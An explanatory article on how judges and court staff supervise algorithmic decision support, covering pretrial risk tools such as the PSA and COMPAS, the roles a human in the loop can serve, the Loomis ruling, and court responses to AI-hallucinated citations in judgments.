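# The roles of judges and court staff who supervise algorithmic decision support

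## Decision-support systems in courts and the people around them

A decision-support system is software whose output informs a decision that a human formally makes. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, find earlier rulings, check whether an appeal meets the formal requirements, and summarise or draft documents. The California Courts' public explainer, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, gives the usual assurance that the final decision always lies with a judge. This assurance does not specify what the judge is meant to achieve by having the final say, or what the clerks, officers and administrators who handle the output earlier are meant to achieve.

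### What reaches the judge

Some systems give the judge a score or a recommendation. The best documented are risk assessment instruments, which estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. Several US states and many large cities use one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for pretrial release decisions. Its nine factors cover the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and earlier convictions, missed court dates and sentences to incarceration. The points for each answer convert into two scales from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for a new arrest. A separate flag marks an elevated chance of an arrest for violence. This account comes from the *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps US courts adopt the tool.

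Few of these tools are artificial intelligence in the current sense. Most rest on older statistical methods, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of the research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The tools predict better than chance, though not by a wide margin. Across studies of six pretrial instruments, the area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This figure is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court than to one who did not.

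Other systems return the results of a search or check. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, list several possible uses. Software could compare a complaint with the response and suggest related case law, examine an appeal for compliance with formal and technical requirements, or check that documents are consistent. The judge can open any ruling that the search returns, but the screen does not show which rulings it missed.

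Other systems generate summaries and drafts, such as hearing minutes, digests of long submissions and routine orders. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its network of member states, and 46% of the 33 that answered confirmed that their courts used generative AI. The most common uses were summarising documents and other editorial help, and none reported using it to estimate the outcome of a case numerically. These systems are known to hallucinate, which means they produce statements that their sources do not support. CEPEJ therefore wants judges to verify that a summary matches the original. The advice is sound, but a judge who follows it strictly has to read the original anyway, and so loses much of the time that the summary saved.

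### From developer to appeal

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good tool to trace from start to finish because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) has described most of the steps. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created it in 2013. Its researchers began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half of the cases. The rest had incomplete data or involved people the court had kept in jail, so researchers couldn't observe whether they would have missed a court date if released.

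Jurisdictions get the PSA for free, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile, *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. Companies supply other tools, such as COMPAS. In either case, someone local has to decide to adopt the tool, and APPR lists judges, court administrators, pretrial staff, prosecutors, defence lawyers and the sheriff among those whose support is essential.

The jurisdiction next configures the tool. APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) requires it to keep the researchers' definitions of the nine factors, but it names its own data sources for each and clarifies how staff should treat uncommon circumstances. It also writes a local table that helps turn scores into conditions of release, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. The suggestion that reaches the judge therefore combines a prediction with county policy, and two counties could attach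 different conditions to the same scores. Technicians then build the tool into the court's or jail's existing software or install it separately. APPR notes that some jurisdictions cannot alter their own systems because a private vendor owns them, or because the systems are decades old and no one has the expertise to change them.

In most places, staff then look up each defendant in local databases and enter the answers, and the software calculates the score. Staff also need out-of-state records, which mostly come through a national crime database that not every agency is allowed to use. Some jurisdictions have automated part of the lookup, so people see fewer of the answers. The Bureau of Justice Assistance does not list an interview as necessary, so a score can exist before anyone has questioned the defendant.

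The software produces a report with the scores, the answers used to calculate them and the suggested conditions. The report goes to the judge and, in most jurisdictions, to the prosecutor and the defence. The judge does not have to follow the report and may release or detain the defendant as the law allows.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use simple notation to describe what the judge adds. The tool and the judge both use the recorded facts, X. The tool's prediction is f(X), a fixed calculation on those facts. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that the data do not capture, such as an expression of remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Ideally, the judge contributes U and the tool reduces the effect of ε on the judge.

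A detained defendant can usually ask a higher court to review the judge's decision. The process in APPR's guide ends with that decision, and nobody in it is responsible for correcting a wrong answer after the report goes out.

The people involved are somewhat different when a system generates a draft. A technology company trains the model, a court authority signs the contract, a clerk or judge supplies the case file and the instructions, and the judge edits the draft. CEPEJ wants the contract to specify who is liable when the system fails.

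### In the loop, on the loop

A human in the loop sees each output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect, as a judge does when reading a risk score before ruling on bail. A human on the loop watches a running system and steps in when something looks wrong, without approving each output. An administrator who reviews the month's scores and detention figures has this second role.

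*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how law places people in automated decisions, uses "in the loop" broadly enough to include some people whom others would describe as "on the loop". For courts, the narrower usage seems worth keeping because it distinguishes the judge, who sees only a single case, from the administrator, who sees only the pattern across cases.

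A human in the loop is not necessarily useful. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count even a person who only rubber-stamps the system's output. They also point out that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the loop is defined. In their example of a lift, no human is in the loop if the task is to move the car between floors, but the passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, the judge is the only person in the loop if it covers just the bail ruling, but if it covers everything that produced the score, it also includes the officer who typed in the answers.

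An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised field trial of the PSA, judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time and overrode them the other 30%.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

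A high rate of agreement does not by itself show the bias, because a judge who usually follows a good recommendation may be right to. Frequent overrides do not rule it out either, since a judge could reject the sound recommendations and accept the bad ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and they cite a study in which the influence of the recommendations shrank over time. Their evidence is overwhelmingly American, and because it concerns risk scores, it cannot simply be applied to summaries, where a judge who has not read the file has nothing to compare the output with.

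### Roles, tasks and powers

A person's role in the process is what they are there to achieve, as distinct from the tasks they carry out and the powers they are allowed to use. For example, an officer who completes a risk assessment has the task of answering a set of questions and the power to open criminal records. The officer's role could still be either to vouch for the answers or merely to enter them into the system before court begins.

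A person's role determines which powers they need. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles and give examples of how these powers differ. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify the result needs to understand how the machine reached it, but could do without the power to change it. Someone who is there to absorb liability may only need to be present, without any powers.

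A role is explicit when a law, ruling or policy states it, and implicit when others rely on someone to play it even though no text assigns it to them. Role ambiguity is uncertainty about what a person is supposed to achieve, and it takes three forms.

Sometimes nobody states what role judges and staff have in supervising a tool. Since 2010 the Basque Country has used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence between partners. Its makers designed it for police officers, and judges received it later. The EDPS reports that judges and police often lacked the training to interpret the results and were unsure how to use the scores in their decisions. In some instances they followed the scores without critical evaluation. Authority to override a tool does not make up for the lack of a defined role, as an employment service in Poland shows. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm there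 sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisors had authority to override it but no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS (2026) has since published a checklist in which it asks organisations to define and document human oversight clearly.

Ambiguity can also arise when one person has several roles. A judge who is there to correct the tool should depart from its recommendation only where it is mistaken. But if the same judge is also there to give the defendant a hearing before a human being who listens, a sick parent or a new job may deserve weight even if it predicts nothing about the next court date. An override on that ground serves the hearing and may make the prediction less accurate. Crootof and colleagues accept that such balancing is often unavoidable and ask only that rule-makers be open about it. For courts,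 the groundwork is still under way. The first question in AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, a Dutch doctoral project that runs until 2027, is what oversight aims to achieve in courts and what it means for a judge to be both a professional and a human in the loop.

Finally, one role may be split among several people, each of whom assumes that someone else holds it. This form is the hardest for any one of them to notice, because each person's own task looks complete.

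### A bail hearing

The following case is an invention and serves as the running example.

Police arrest a man for burglary. The next morning a pretrial officer, who works for the court, searches the criminal-history database and fills in a risk assessment. The database shows a six-year-old robbery charge that the prosecutor dropped, but the officer misreads the entry and records a prior violent conviction. The software computes a high score and recommends detention, which goes further than the conditions of release that a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report suggests. The judge has a few minutes for the hearing. The court administration bought the tool from a vendor two years ago and chose the score at which it recommends detention instead of release.

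The officer, who had the record open, was best placed to notice the mistake, but people are poor at catching errors they have just made, and no colleague repeats the search. The software does the same arithmetic whether an answer is true or false, and the vendor never sees the man's record.

The defendant knows that no court convicted him of robbery, but he can say so only if someone shows him the answers used to calculate his score. His lawyer has the report if this court shares it, as most PSA courts do, but may have met him only shortly before the hearing and may trust the official record. The prosecutor can look up the old case but has little reason to.

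The judge sees "prior violent conviction: yes" and cannot tell from the entry that it is false. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the error is in X, the information that the judge and the tool share. It can therefore count twice, first in the score and again when the judge reads the man's history and concludes that the score makes sense. The judge will not learn of the error in the courtroom unless somebody objects. The judge may still override the recommendation for another reason, such as the man's steady job. The man would then go home, but the false conviction would stay in the court's system and could be used again if he were rearrested.

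The officer, the defence and the judge might each count on the others to check for errors. The officer may expect the defence to object to anything wrong, the defence may trust the official record, and the judge may assume that both have checked.

The court administration could find the error if it regularly compared a sample of completed assessments with the underlying records. Monthly totals would not reveal it, since one wrong answer barely changes an average. A higher court could correct the detention order if the defence raised the point on appeal. Otherwise, the appeal judges would read a file in which the conviction appears as a fact.

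## The purposes a human in the loop can serve

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop seldom say why. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for that human, each a possible reason for the requirement, and some have nothing to do with making the system more accurate.

### Improving the result

A human in a corrective role is there to make the output more accurate. The role takes three forms, depending on what is wrong with the output.

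Error correction deals with outputs that are factually wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of benefit fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The reviewers seem to have helped, but a check that lets through so many false accusations is a poor one. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. In the bail example, the error corrector would be whoever opens the old robbery case and sees that the prosecutor dropped it.

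Situational correction deals with outputs that are sound in general but wrong for the case at hand. Suppose a defendant's record shows three missed court dates, and he was in hospital for all of them. The form contains no factual error to correct, but a judge who knows why he missed the dates can see that the score overstates the risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court left sentencing judges free to reject parts of a risk assessment.

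Bias correction addresses outputs that may fit the data but reflect an unfairness that society rejects. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, residents of the first are arrested more often for the same conduct. A score can then predict arrests accurately and still be unfair to those residents. This kind of bias is hard for a judge to correct from the bench because it shows only across many defendants, whereas situational correction depends on a fact about one defendant.

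A human in a resilience role takes over from a system, or stops it, when it malfunctions or breaks down. An error corrector, by contrast, changes one output of a system that is otherwise running. In court, a judge fills the resilience role when ruling on bail while the criminal-history database is down. The judge must still be able to assess a defendant without a score.

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) applied the nine roles to consumer lending, using interviews with German banking staff and other experts. They found two situations that did not fit. In the first, the credit software reaches neither a clear yes nor a clear no, so it shows a yellow light and a risk analyst decides. The software has not failed and there is no recommendation to correct, so they propose widening the resilience role to include such handovers. They also propose a new role, special case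 handling, for staff who recognise that the software cannot represent someone's circumstances. One adviser described a man who had taken severance pay ten months before his pension began. He had enough to live on, but the software treated him as having no income.

Special case handling is close to situational correction, except that the person sets the system aside instead of adjusting its output. A pretrial officer might do this for a defendant who has spent his adult life abroad, because the officer can learn almost nothing about him from his clean local record.

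### Respecting the person judged

A human in a justificatory role gives reasons for the decision so that the person affected can accept or contest it. Accountability, which is easily confused with this role, concerns who bears the consequences if the decision turns out badly. A judge who tells a defendant why he must stay in jail is justifying the decision, but if the judge actually relied on a score and thought of the reason afterwards, the explanation is only a rationalisation.

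A human in a dignitary role protects the dignity of the people a decision affects. The concern is that an automated decision treats a person as an object by reducing them to the data held about them. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong argument that a human helps from a weak one.

The strong argument is that the human's presence itself shows respect, because a decision as serious as detention should come from a fellow person rather than software. The weak argument is that the human matters because of what they do, such as taking account of individual circumstances or letting the defendant challenge the decision.

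If software listened to the defendant, explained its decision clearly and corrected his record when he proved it wrong, a human judge would add nothing to his dignity under the weak argument, but under the strong argument he would still lack something without one.

The strong argument has trouble with a judge who reads the score, never looks up and orders detention within two minutes. A human was present, but it is hard to see much respect in that hearing. Defenders of the argument could reply that presence means paying attention to the defendant, but attention is something the judge does, so they would be moving towards the weak argument. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar whom Crootof and colleagues cite, dismisses the strong argument as "neo-Luddite".

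The strong argument still has some merit. Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, links the feeling of being heard to an encounter with a human. A defendant might not get that feeling from software, however well it responded. But this is partly a claim about people's reactions, which could change as they get used to such systems.

The weak argument is easier to defend, but it leaves the dignitary role with little content beyond correcting, justifying and answering for decisions. A court that relies on this argument would have to say which of these tasks the judge is there to do.

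### Answering, reassuring, slowing down

The purpose of an accountability role is to make someone legally or morally responsible for the outcome. In court, the obvious candidate is the judge who signs the order. Crootof and colleagues consider the role legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Someone who lacks these may be only a "liability sponge", there to absorb the blame, and becomes a "moral crumple zone" if taking the blame also protects the system and the people behind it.

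A human in a stand-in role serves as proof that someone has done something about the risks of automation. Unlike a human in an accountability role, this person doesn't have to be someone others can blame. A court might announce that a judge reviews every score, and the announcement would serve its purpose even if the reviews were worthless. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins, though they offer no count.

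A "warm body" is a human kept in the loop to preserve a job. Being present is enough, as it can be for a stand-in, but here the worker benefits. Court clerks might campaign for a rule requiring one of them to recheck every filing the software has checked. They would probably argue that this catches errors, and it might, but better software might catch more. A court that took the argument at face value would not see that it was also deciding about jobs.

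A human in a friction role slows the process down and, unlike an error corrector, can succeed without finding any mistakes. For example, a rule requiring a judge to hold a hearing before anyone is jailed based on a score creates friction, whatever the judge decides.

A human in an interface role helps people use the system. A pretrial officer does this when turning a messy criminal history into yes-or-no answers, or when telling a defendant what a score of 5 means. Explaining the score does not require the officer to justify the detention or to think the score is a good reason to detain anyone. Crootof and colleagues treat the interface role as a borderline case because the person filling it may only appear to be in the loop.

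### Dividing the work by strengths

A common way to choose among these roles is to ask what humans and machines each do better. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed the strengths of each for air traffic control. He judged machines better at routine, repetitive work and humans better at improvising. Such lists became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Under this approach to bail decisions, the software would supply consistency and the judge would notice whatever the record left out.

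Crootof and colleagues accept that there is some truth in these lists, but they object to the assumption that pairing a human with a machine combines the strengths of both. They call this assumption the MABA-MABA trap. Adding a machine changes the human's work. A judge who used to assess defendants now also checks the machine's assessments. This takes sustained vigilance, which people are bad at. Skills fade with disuse. People may also show automation bias, or depart from the machine's advice in biased ways.

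Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise treat whether a tool predicts better than an unaided judge and what happens when a judge who keeps the final decision receives the tool's recommendation as separate questions.

A judge who corrects some of a tool's mistakes can still increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose a tool recommends either release or detention and is wrong in 20 cases out of 100. The judge reverses half of the 20 wrong recommendations, but also 15 of the 80 right ones. The 10 mistakes the judge missed and the 15 new ones add up to 25, five more than the tool would have made alone.

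Suppose a tool has an error rate of e, and a judge reverses a share c of its wrong recommendations and a share w of its right ones. Their combined error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w, so the judge improves on the tool only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, the judge must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one, and if it is wrong 10% of the time, more than nine times as likely. A more accurate tool is therefore harder for an equally capable judge to improve on.

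How the machine presents information also matters. In 1979, instruments at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed a valve as closed when it was open, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. Staff took steps that uncovered the core, and part of it melted. The bail judge similarly has nothing on the screen that shows whether anyone has checked the conviction.

Humans and machines can still work well together. For a time, teams of a human and a computer played better chess than either did alone. But a court can find out whether its judges and software work well together only by testing them in combination.

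### One override, many verdicts

Suppose the defence lawyer in the bail example mentions that the man has held the same job for four years, and the judge gives this as the reason for releasing him. Nobody notices the false conviction. Whether the judge did well depends on the purpose the judge was meant to serve.

| Role | Did the judge do well? |
|---|---|
| Error correction | No. The man went home, but the false conviction is still on file. |
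| Situational correction | Yes, if a steady job really does make him more likely to return. |
| Bias correction | One case cannot show this. If the judge regularly favours people with jobs, unemployed defendants lose out. |
| Resilience | The question does not arise, because the software was running normally. |
| Justificatory | Yes. The judge gave a reason that the prosecutor could dispute. |
| Dignitary, strong argument | Yes, and the judge would have done just as well by detaining him. |
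| Dignitary, weak argument | Partly. His lawyer spoke for him, but nobody gave him a chance to dispute the conviction. |
| Accountability | Partly. The judge had the power to decide, but little time and a false record. |
| Stand-in | Yes. The court can point to the override as proof that its judges think for themselves. |
| Friction | Yes, a little. The hearing took long enough for the lawyer to mention the job. |
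| Warm body | Yes. The judge still has a job. |
| Interface | No. Nobody explained to the man what had produced his score. |

A court that counted overrides to check whether its judges were correcting the software would record this case as a success.

Fuller reasons might have exposed the false conviction. If the judge had said "despite your conviction for a violent offence", the man could have objected immediately. The justificatory role would then have helped with error correction.

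### Where the purposes collide

Tailoring decisions to individuals can conflict with treating like cases alike. Crootof and colleagues warn that if individual tailoring becomes the default, the system loses the fairness that comes from applying the same rule to everyone. For example, one judge might release a man because he has a steady job, while another judge who gives little weight to employment detains a man with the same risk score and an equally steady job.

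*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that judges often followed consistent rules, but the rules differed from judge to judge, so similar cases had different outcomes. This weakens the defence that overrides let judges respond to the individual. A judge who releases everyone with a steady job is applying a personal rule, and a single override cannot show whether the judge applied such a rule or responded to the person's circumstances.

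A consistent rule can still treat unlike cases alike, for example by counting a missed court date even when the defendant was in the hospital. American lawmakers introduced mandatory sentencing rules to reduce the differences between judges, and the courts later gave judges back much of their discretion.

Friction slows a court down, and courts often adopt the software to save time. It can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. If a court lengthens its bail hearings from five minutes to ten, a three-hour session covers 18 defendants instead of 36, and the other 18 may spend another night in jail. The court could reduce this harm by requiring the longer hearing only when the judge is inclined to detain.

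The reassurance a visible human provides can make people less likely to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They infer that a human in the loop could make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the human's reasons were good. That reassurance could make a defence lawyer less likely to check the record. The legal scholar Ben Green similarly objects that requirements for human oversight often lend legitimacy to faulty tools without fixing them.

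The same study gives courts a reason not to rely on a visible judge for public acceptance. The source of the data, meaning whether it was gathered for that particular decision or compiled by a third party, influenced perceived legitimacy far more than who made the decision did.

Accountability can conflict with explanation too. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that there is an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining technically how a result came about. In court, this might happen with drafting software. If a judge only accepts or rejects a finished draft, the source of the text is clear, but the judge had little part in writing it. Reworking the draft through twenty rounds of instructions makes it more fully the judge's own, but may make it impossible to reconstruct why a given passage is there.

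Some of these conflicts have no solution that serves every purpose. Crootof and colleagues think judges might deserve a central role in sentencing even if software predicted reoffending more accurately, because dignity and giving reasons are valuable. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime could reasonably disagree. Better data on the software's accuracy would not resolve that disagreement, because it would be about what sentencing is for.

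### What the list leaves out for courts

The nine roles are reasons one might add a human to an algorithmic process. But courts added software to a process that judges already ran, in which they had long heard both sides, applied the law and given reasons without an algorithm's score.

This may explain why the list has no entry for making the decision. A detention order has legal force because someone with judicial authority made it. Accountability comes close, but being answerable for a decision is different from having the authority to make it. That authority also doesn't depend on how well the software works. The judge would still have to make the decision even if the tool were almost perfect and left few errors to correct.

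*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a distinction that fits courts better. A human in the loop is part of the decision, whereas an overseer corrects the system from outside. The same person can hold both positions, but then lacks the distance of an outside overseer. The bail judge is plainly part of the decision, so if the court also expects the judge to oversee the software, the judge has to look critically at a process that includes their own rulings.

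In Germany, the two positions rest on different laws. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the constitutional guarantee of judicial independence limits how far courts may automate, and the EU's AI regulation separately requires human supervision of decision-support systems. A judge could satisfy the constitution by deciding independently and still supervise the software poorly.

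Judicial independence also limits who can give a judge any of the nine roles. A court administration can tell a clerk to check ten files a day against the original records, but it would interfere in a judge's decisions if it told the judge to override more often or to stop giving weight to steady jobs.

In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to overseeing algorithmic decision support. Banks concludes that the task is too big for judges alone.

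The list also barely covers the people whom the decision affects. Züger and colleagues found that loan applicants who apply online increasingly act as humans in the loop, because the result depends on what they enter. Someone without a lawyer who fills in a court's online form is in a similar position. If the form has no field for the most important fact, the judge may never learn of it.

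## The judge as decision-maker and giver of reasons

Official texts on courtroom software usually start with the rule that the judge decides. The German government's position, as heise online reports it, is that a human must make the final decision in a legal dispute and answer for it personally. As decision-maker, the judge settles the case by their own judgment. Giving reasons is a separate role, but courts also use it to check how the judge carried out the first role. Because nobody can watch a judge decide, the parties and the appeal court look at the reasons to see what settled the case.

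A judge's reasons are weaker proof than they seem that the judge made the decision. A judge can give good reasons for a result that a score suggested, and software can now write reasons too.

### The score in Eric Loomis's sentence

The best-known ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still weigh them at sentencing.

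The background report that the judge ordered on Loomis included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

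The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

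Loomis argued that any use of the risk scores at sentencing denied him due process. Northpointe treats its calculation as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. He also claimed a right to a sentence based on him as an individual, but COMPAS compares people with groups. Finally, he objected that the scores took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers listed in the report, such as his twelve earlier arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. The judge could use the scores alongside other information to reach an individual sentence. Counting sex made the scores more accurate because men reoffend more often than women on average, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The court's answer about accuracy seems the weakest, because a man who confirms that he has twelve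 arrests still cannot tell whether the software gave them too much weight.

The court allowed judges to use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the conditions of probation and supervision, and to help assess whether an offender would be safe to supervise in the community, as long as the score is not the deciding factor in that assessment. It barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

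These rules are hard to reconcile. A judge who concludes that an offender is too dangerous to supervise in the community has more or less decided to imprison him. And if one offender can avoid prison because of a low score, another can lose that chance because of a high one. When the judge in Loomis's case ruled out probation, the decision answered both the permitted question of whether Loomis could be safely supervised in the community and the forbidden question of whether to imprison him.

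The court also required written warnings in every background report that includes a COMPAS assessment. Besides the limits on use, these tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and any such tool needs constant monitoring.
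- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

An example in the ruling shows why a judge might need the warnings. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision can score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The state's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. But a judge learns from the warnings only to be careful. For example, a judge who reads that the scores may be too high for minority offenders does not learn how much to discount a particular score.

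The last requirement concerns reasons. A judge who uses COMPAS must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately about how judges should use COMPAS. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that the supreme court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had then denied Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

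### What the other reasons prove

Loomis's sentence stood largely because of what the sentencing judge said at a later hearing. Without the COMPAS report, the judge explained, the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The supreme court accepted this and concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. The court's reliance on other factors contains roughly this argument:

1. The seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history independently support the sentence.
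2. If other factors independently support a sentence, the score did not determine it.
3. Therefore, the score did not determine Loomis's sentence.

Step 2 is false. The other factors can support a sentence that the score determined, because the law usually allows a range of sentences and the score may have led the judge to choose one within it. Step 1 establishes that the other factors could justify the sentence imposed, but the conclusion requires that the judge would have imposed the same sentence whatever the score was.

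Suppose the reasons in a judge's ruling would justify any sentence from four to seven years in prison. The judge would have given five years without the algorithm's risk score, but sees that the score is high and gives six. The reasons are true and sufficient to justify six years, so an appeal court that checked them would find nothing wrong, even though the score added a year.

The sentencing judge's later statement at least addresses the right question. But it is a guess about a hearing that never took place, made by someone who had seen the score and was defending the sentence. The guess may well have been correct, but nobody, including the judge, could check it.

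The word "independently" is also a problem because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, as did the judge's other reasons. The judge said that the score had reinforced a view formed on other grounds, but much of the same history counted twice, like the false conviction in the bail example.

Roggensack distinguishes considering a score, which she defines as observing or weighing it, from relying on it. This distinction does not help much, because there is little point in weighing a score unless doing so can sometimes change the sentence, and when it does, the sentence depends on the score.

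The duty to name other factors still rules out a sentence that only the score could support, and it gives an appeal court something to review. A judge who wrote down a provisional sentence before looking at the score would provide better evidence of the score's influence, because any later change would be visible. This would have been awkward in Loomis's case because the score was attached to the report that the judge needed to read first.

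### When the software writes the reasons

Judges who used COMPAS still had to write their own reasons. A language model can write reasons for almost any result, so even the modest protection in *Loomis* becomes doubtful.

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) shows the limits of what a court can establish afterwards. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge in Johannesburg refused, and in a further judgment ordered that the children stay where they were while the father tried to appeal. Shortly before three judges reviewed that order in May 2026, the father's side filed a list of 11 discrepancies in the judgment, although the ruling's table has 12.

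Some of the cases were real but had the wrong citation. Some quotations joined passages from different cases. One authority, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist, though the judgment cited it in five paragraphs. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a senior law librarian confirmed it. The judgment attributed some of the references to the mother's junior counsel, who had not supplied them.

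All three judges upheld the order. Two thought it was correct and saw no need to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately. She considered an AI hallucination the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case, but she did not find that the acting judge had used AI, because nobody had yet heard his side. If she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court. Instead, she decided the matter afresh under law that did exist and reached the same result.

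That was a sensible remedy, since it gave the father a judge who applied real law to his case. But it left her own test unused, and the test will be hard for anyone to use. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, notes that her statement does not bind other courts and that litigants could rarely prove a breach. South African law keeps judges' deliberations confidential and presumes that they honour their oath. The father's lawyers had evidence only because the citations were wrong, and a machine-written judgment with accurate citations would have given them none.

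India's Supreme Court has a rule that avoids this difficulty. In a July 2026 case that Opperman quotes, it held that a decision relying on invented precedents is no decision at all, even if the precedents had no bearing on the result. Anyone can apply this rule by looking up the citations. It is a good way to keep invented cases out of the law but a poor way to find out who decided, because a judge can think hard about a case and still let one false reference through, or sign a machine's work in which every reference is in order.

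A bad citation may also make no difference to whether a ruling stands. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports on a labour commissioner who relied on a judgment that did not exist. The Labour Court criticised him for apparently using AI without checking it, but it held his ruling void because the employer, the Post Office, was under a form of insolvency protection that barred the proceedings.

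Disclosure would make Opperman's test easier to apply, but courts disagree about whether to require it. According to Webber Wentzel, English guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand explicitly allows them not to disclose chatbot use. CEPEJ holds that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling were prepared with help from generative AI. South Africa's unpublished draft policy would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution by AI and name the tool.

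*AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes a South African case from August in which a borrower claimed that his bank had ignored some of his car payments. The judge used ChatGPT to reconcile the borrower's records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment, and vouched for the result after checking it. The borrower lost, but he knows where the figures came from and can redo the arithmetic. If a judge disclosed that AI had drafted three paragraphs of legal reasoning, the litigant would have no calculation to redo, but an appeal court would at least know which paragraphs to examine.

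### Quebec's line between polishing and reasoning

In March 2026 *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that did not exist. On 4 September the heads of the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts issued joint guidelines on generative AI. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) and *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026) describe the limits the guidelines set.

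Judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written. They may also use it to do administrative work, find information within a specified set of sources, and produce purely descriptive summaries of texts. They may not use it for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of their reasons. A judge who is unsure should not use it.

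For now, judges will find it hard to use AI even for permitted tasks, such as polishing a judgment. None of the four courts has an approved, secure tool, and under the guidelines, judges should not put draft judgments or notes on current cases into commercial tools.

Quebec is stricter than the position Opperman found in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, where courts generally seem to accept drafting support if the judge verifies the output and remains responsible. The disagreement is about whether reasons only report a decision, in which case someone else can write them, or whether writing them is part of deciding. If it is, a judge who hands over the draft also hands over some of the decision.

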